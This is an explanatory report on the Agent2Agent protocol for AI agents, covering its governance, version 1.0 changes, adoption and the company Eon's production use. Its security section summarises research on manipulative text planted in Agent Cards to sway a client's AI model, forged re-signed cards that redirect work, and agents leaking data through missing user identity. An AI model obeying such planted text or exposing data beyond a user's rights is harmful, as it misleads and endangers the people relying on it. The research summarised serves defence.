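ACP started at the Linux Foundation before A2A but did not become the common standard. Google's head start in recruiting companies more likely explains A2A's success, although IBM never said this was the deciding factor. The June transfer probably made IBM's decision to merge easier, because IBM could join a project at the foundation that already hosted ACP, and have a formal vote in it, instead of handing its work to Google.

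### Why AGNTCY stayed separate

Cisco's AGNTCY also moved to the Linux Foundation, but as a separate project. Cisco had released it as open source in March 2025 with the agent-software companies LangChain and Galileo. The foundation accepted it on 29 July, with Cisco, Dell, Google Cloud, Oracle and IBM's subsidiary Red Hat as formative members (Linux Foundation, 2025). By then more than 65 companies supported it.

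ACP and A2A had both offered a way for agents to communicate with each other. AGNTCY mostly provides services that support this communication: a directory for finding agents, a way to verify their identity, a messaging system called SLIM and tools for monitoring what agents do. A company can list its A2A agent in an AGNTCY directory and send the agent's messages over SLIM. AGNTCY's directories can also list MCP servers, so merging AGNTCY into A2A would have tied services meant for several protocols to one.

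A2A and AGNTCY still overlap in places. AGNTCY has its own format for describing what an agent can do, the Open Agent Schema Framework, which shares some functions with A2A's Agent Card. Google also promised in its donation post to work with partners on further standards for agent identity, security and reputation, and AGNTCY was already building identity tools. But Cisco had little reason to give up a separate project, because it could vote on A2A through the TSC while continuing to develop the services around it, and Google had joined both projects.

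## The stable version, real use and the move to the Agentic AI Foundation in 2026

The A2A project released version 1.0, its first stable version, on 12 March 2026. Companies could now build on the protocol without expecting its format to keep changing, but the new version broke software they had already written. By November 2026 the latest stable version was 1.0.1, and 1.1 was a release candidate, according to Rijo's *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2026).

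### What version 1.0 changed

The previous version, 0.3, dated from July 2025. Version 1.0 moved or renamed much of what developers' code looked for:

| Item | Version 0.3 | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's address | `url`, at the top level of the Agent Card | `url`, inside `supportedInterfaces` |
| The client's role in a message | `user` | `ROLE_USER` |
| A text part | `{"kind": "text", "text": "Hello"}` | `{"text": "Hello"}` |
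| A task under way | `working` | `TASK_STATE_WORKING` |
| The call that cancels a task | `tasks/cancel` | `CancelTask` |

The new format follows Protocol Buffers, a system for defining messages precisely enough that software can generate code from the definitions. In 0.3, the `kind` label showed whether a part held text, a file or data, whereas in 1.0 a program determines this from which field is present. Ghumare points out that the change affects every parser written for the old format.

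*The A2A 1.0 Milestone*, a post on Google's developer forum, reports a test of whether software on versions 0.3 and 1.0 of the protocol works together. The test paired a 0.3 client and a 1.0 client with each of three servers: one on 0.3, one on 1.0, and one on 1.0 with a compatibility setting switched on. Five of the six pairings worked. The 0.3 client failed with the 1.0 server without that setting, because it found no `url` where it expected one in the Agent Card and stopped before sending a message.

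A server's developer can prevent this by listing a 0.3 interface on the card and turning on compatibility in the SDK. The setting is off by default, so a company that upgrades its server without changing it cuts off every customer still on 0.3. The test agent only returned a greeting, so the test doesn't show how well streams, webhooks and long tasks work when translated between versions.

Version negotiation should make later upgrades easier. The card lists a protocol version for each address, the client sends its own version in an `A2A-Version` header, and a server that doesn't support that version returns a specific error. This didn't help the 0.3 client in the test, which failed while reading the card.

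Version 1.0 also added multi-tenancy, which lets one server run agents for many customers. A request can carry a `tenant` value that the server uses to route it. A2A doesn't define a format for this value, so each server's developer has to design the rest of the multi-tenancy system. The release also added `ListTasks`, which lets a client look up its tasks. Ghumare writes that before this, a client that lost its task identifiers also lost the work.

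The SDKs lagged behind the specification. The JavaScript SDK reached version 1.0 on 22 July, four months after the specification did. Microsoft's *A2A v1 Is Here* (2026) announced support in the company's .NET agent framework in April, when the packages were still in preview.

### What a signed Agent Card proves

A client sends work to the address on the Agent Card, so an attacker who alters the card can redirect the work. Version 0.3 had introduced a field for signatures, and version 1.0 set out exactly how to produce and check one:

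1. The provider converts the card to a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no extra spaces, so that the same content always produces the same bytes.
2. The provider signs those bytes with a private key and adds the signature to the card.
3. The client converts the card it received to the same form, leaving out the signature, and checks the result with the provider's public key. If anyone has changed the address or any other signed field, the check fails.

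A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed this exact card, but not who that holder is. A fraudster could copy a trusted company's card, change the address and sign the copy with a new key, and the signature would be valid. The client therefore needs another way to learn which keys belong to companies it trusts.

The Linux Foundation and Google describe signed cards as "cryptographic identity verification", which is accurate only if the client has that knowledge. Ghumare puts it more carefully: "Signing fixes card integrity. It does not fix identity".

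In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) warn that even a correctly signed card can exaggerate an agent's skills or include text written to manipulate the client's AI model. The model may read that text when choosing an agent, before the agent has done any work.

### How much companies use A2A

The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) gave the most widely repeated adoption figure, more than 150 supporting organisations. A week later, Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) reported over 100 supporting technology companies, the same figure Google gave in June 2025. Google may have counted only technology companies, or it may have reused the old number. Both figures count declarations of support, and the launch statements showed that a company can declare support without building anything.

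GitHub stars are even weaker evidence, because any user can star a project with one click, often just to bookmark it. A2A's main repository had more than 22,000 stars in April 2026 and roughly 25,000 in August, by the Agentic AI Foundation's count.

The foundation's project page shows a much lower figure, 6,198, down 70% from the previous year. This is probably the number of new stars in a year. If so, A2A gained about 20,700 the year before, and the two years add up to about 26,900, close to the reported total. Interest in the repository has therefore probably fallen since the launch, as it does for many new projects. This doesn't show whether companies are using A2A more or less.

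Support in the large clouds is better evidence, because Google, Microsoft and AWS had to build it. Developers can deploy A2A agents on several Google Cloud services. Agents in Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry can offer A2A addresses and find outside agents, and AWS's Bedrock AgentCore can host A2A servers. AWS had not named such a product when it joined the project in June 2025. But cloud support shows only that customers can use A2A, and the Linux Foundation's announcement doesn't include the number of customers or calls.

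The strongest public examples of A2A in use come from phones in China. The Agentic AI Foundation reported that Huawei chose A2A as the standard link between Celia, its operating system's built-in assistant, and agents inside apps. Celia can give an app's agent a long task, get recommendations from it or operate the app through it. Tencent's WeChat is connecting to the assistants of Huawei and other phone makers so that users can ask an assistant to send a message or start a call.

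A2A was designed for this situation, in which one company's agent gives work to another's. Neither Huawei nor Tencent has a vote on the Technical Steering Committee (TSC). The foundation didn't report how many people use these features, and it has an interest in promoting a protocol it hosts. It also mentioned production use in finance and supply chains but didn't name the companies.

In an independent measurement, Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million internet domains for Agent Cards and found 310, or about one for every 116,000 domains. This suggests that few companies publish agents for strangers to find at the standard address. The count misses cards that companies share privately, so A2A could still be common inside companies and between established partners.

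### Eon's experience

In *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), Rachel Neriya Schifter describes how the cloud-data company Eon uses the protocol. The foundation would benefit from a favourable account, but Schifter is frank about what the protocol lacks.

Eon's assistant, Buzz, answers questions about a company's cloud systems, customer records, support requests and call transcripts. A central agent passes each question to a specialist agent and assembles the reply. Eon didn't use A2A for the roughly twenty specialists that run in the same service, because an ordinary function call is enough there.

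Three kinds of specialist agent had to run separately from Buzz. One investigates problems and holds live-system credentials that Buzz shouldn't have. Another, the Eon agent, maintains the company's shared data definitions and has its own release schedule. The third is a customer's agent, built on the customer's own software, whose code Eon will never see.

Eon could have written a custom connection for each of the first two, but not for agents it knew nothing about, so it needed an interface that neither side had written specifically for the other. With A2A, a customer's administrator enters an address and credentials, Buzz reads the Agent Card, and the next question can go to the new agent. Schifter valued the Agent Card most and would choose A2A again, but wrote that the rest of the protocol was something "we could have built ourselves".

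Eon also uses MCP heavily, and it chooses between the protocols according to which side interprets the data. An MCP server returns rows of data for the caller to interpret, while the Eon agent, reached over A2A, decides which tables to combine and how to define a measure such as "active customer". The distinction is less clear in practice, because Buzz turns each remote agent's card into a tool that its central model can call. The model therefore chooses an A2A agent much as it would choose an MCP tool, as critics of a separate protocol had suggested.

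The first gap Eon found was that A2A has no standard field for the identity of the person asking, although it lets an agent pause for authorisation. Identity matters because "active customer" can mean different things to different teams, and employees have different rights to see data. If Buzz passes on a question without the asker's identity, the remote agent answers as a general service account.

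Eon worked around this by putting the user's name in the `contextId`, the identifier that groups related tasks. The Eon agent extracts the name and reads the data catalogue with that user's own token. This works because Eon controls both agents. Eon chose A2A to work with customers' agents, but it can't rely on this method with them. Under version 1.0, clients should not create their own context identifiers unless they know how the server will handle them.

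Schifter called provenance, the record of where an answer came from, the biggest gap. If Buzz reports that 41,203 tasks succeeded last week, a colleague who wants to check the number needs to know how the agent arrived at it. A2A has no standard way to send enough of that information. Eon wrote an extension that sends it alongside the text, and BeeAI had already written its own extension for citing sources. Unless companies agree on one, an agent from outside may not understand either extension.

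### Security research and the project's response

The missing identity is also a security problem. Suppose an employee's assistant asks a second agent for a sales report, and that agent uses its own credentials to fetch the figures from a database. The database receives only the agent's identity, so it may release records that the employee isn't allowed to see, and its log won't show who asked for them.

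Trent (2026), in *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not*, recommends token exchange. Before calling the database, the agent swaps its access token for a new one that identifies both the employee and the agent and works only for that database. Trent writes that products from AWS and Salesforce already favour this approach. Both companies vote on A2A's direction, but using A2A doesn't oblige anyone to adopt token exchange.

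*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026), which tests requests that pass through several agents, reaches a similar conclusion. It calls for a way to verify who made the original request and for explicit limits on the authority each agent passes on.

In *A2ABreak*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) examined the whole version 1.0 specification. They used a language model to turn its text into 929 formal statements and then into a map of 37 states and 76 transitions. They searched the map for harmful sequences that an attacker could carry out while obeying every rule, even against a target with every optional protection switched on.

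The search found eleven confirmed weaknesses. Besides the loss of identity between agents, A2A doesn't tie a `contextId` to the client that started the conversation, so one client could interfere with another's. A2A also cannot confirm that an agent has the skills it advertises. Measured against expert review, the tool's precision was 73.3%, which is consistent with eleven real weaknesses among fifteen candidates. Lotfi and colleagues studied the specification and didn't test particular products, so developers may already have closed some of these gaps.

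The team reported its two most serious findings, the context and identity problems, to A2A's maintainers. The TSC replied and is working with the researchers on changes to the specification. Security guidance is also on the project's roadmap, though guidance alone wouldn't add the identity field Eon wants.

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues built a checker that looks for dishonest cards before a client uses them. The best language model they tried caught 97.0% of the attacks inserted into real cards and wrongly flagged 1.7% of harmless cards. On a separate set of artificial cards, nine models caught between 25.8% and 92.3% of attacks, so a client's protection would depend heavily on which model it used.

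### The move to the Agentic AI Foundation

The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) announced on 17 August 2026 that it would host A2A. The protocol was already at the Linux Foundation, so it moved from the foundation's general portfolio to the part that specialises in agents, which also hosts MCP. Trent notes that ownership of the specification didn't change.

The project's announcement, *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), describes A2A as a "Growth Stage" project. Projects can apply to the AAIF for growth or impact status, and the names suggest that growth is the earlier stage. Applicants submit proposals to the AAIF's technical governing body, the Technical Committee, and must meet its entry requirements.

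Axios listed Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI, Bloomberg, Shopify and Block as the AAIF's key backers. Linux Foundation bodies like this one charge companies membership fees and usually give the largest payers seats on the governing board, so these companies probably have the most say over the budget. Anthropic and OpenAI, which were not in Google's launch coalition, now support the body that hosts A2A. That doesn't commit either company to using the protocol, since the AAIF also hosts MCP and other projects.

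The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) reported that it had 305 members by October 2026. Royal Bank of Canada and the Gates Foundation had joined that quarter, so organisations that mainly use technology now belong to the wider foundation, though they still have no vote on A2A's technical steering committee.

The TSC appears to have kept its authority over the protocol. Ghumare writes that the version policy and the meetings about breaking changes continue within the AAIF. The AAIF's Technical Committee handles admission, and the eight companies on the TSC still decide what goes into A2A.

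Those companies are due to replace their "startup phase" seats with a lasting arrangement around 23 December 2026. As of early December, they don't appear to have settled on one. The A2A Project's governance rules still list the same eight seats, and neither announcement of the move mentions a change.

### Google's share of the work

The Agentic AI Foundation's *Agent2Agent (A2A)* counts 1,289 contributors from 262 organisations but doesn't break down the work by company. The totals could therefore reflect a broad effort or one in which Google's engineers do most of the work and hundreds of others make small fixes. A breakdown of accepted changes and maintainers by employer would better show how far the project depends on Google.

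Google has only one vote on the TSC, but that doesn't limit its influence over what developers build around A2A. It promotes an "A2Family" of related protocols for payments, shopping and user interfaces. Google and PayPal are developing one of these, the Agent Payments Protocol, which authorises purchases that agents arrange over A2A. More than 60 organisations supported that protocol by April 2026.

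### The response of standards bodies

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) joined the AAIF as an associate member in the quarter to October 2026. It can now follow and contribute to the foundation's work, but membership isn't an endorsement of A2A.

Neither the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, nor the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) appears to have adopted A2A. A2A nonetheless relies on IETF standards for its card signatures and for the fixed address where clients look for a card. Its specification also includes registrations with IANA, which keeps the internet's registries of names and numbers, for that address, a media type and two headers. Registration helps prevent others from using the same names for something else, but it doesn't involve judging whether A2A is a good protocol.

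Individuals have submitted drafts to the IETF to address the identity gap. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* cites Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol, from March 2026, and Pidlisnyi's Agent Passport System, from July. Anyone can submit such a draft, and neither has the IETF's backing. If the IETF adopted a standard for delegated identity, A2A could use it, as it already uses standards for logins.

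IAB Tech Lab, which sets technical standards for online advertising, is a clearer case of a standards body building on A2A. It has published reference agents for buying and selling ads. According to Rijo, the agents use MCP as the primary route and A2A for conversational queries.
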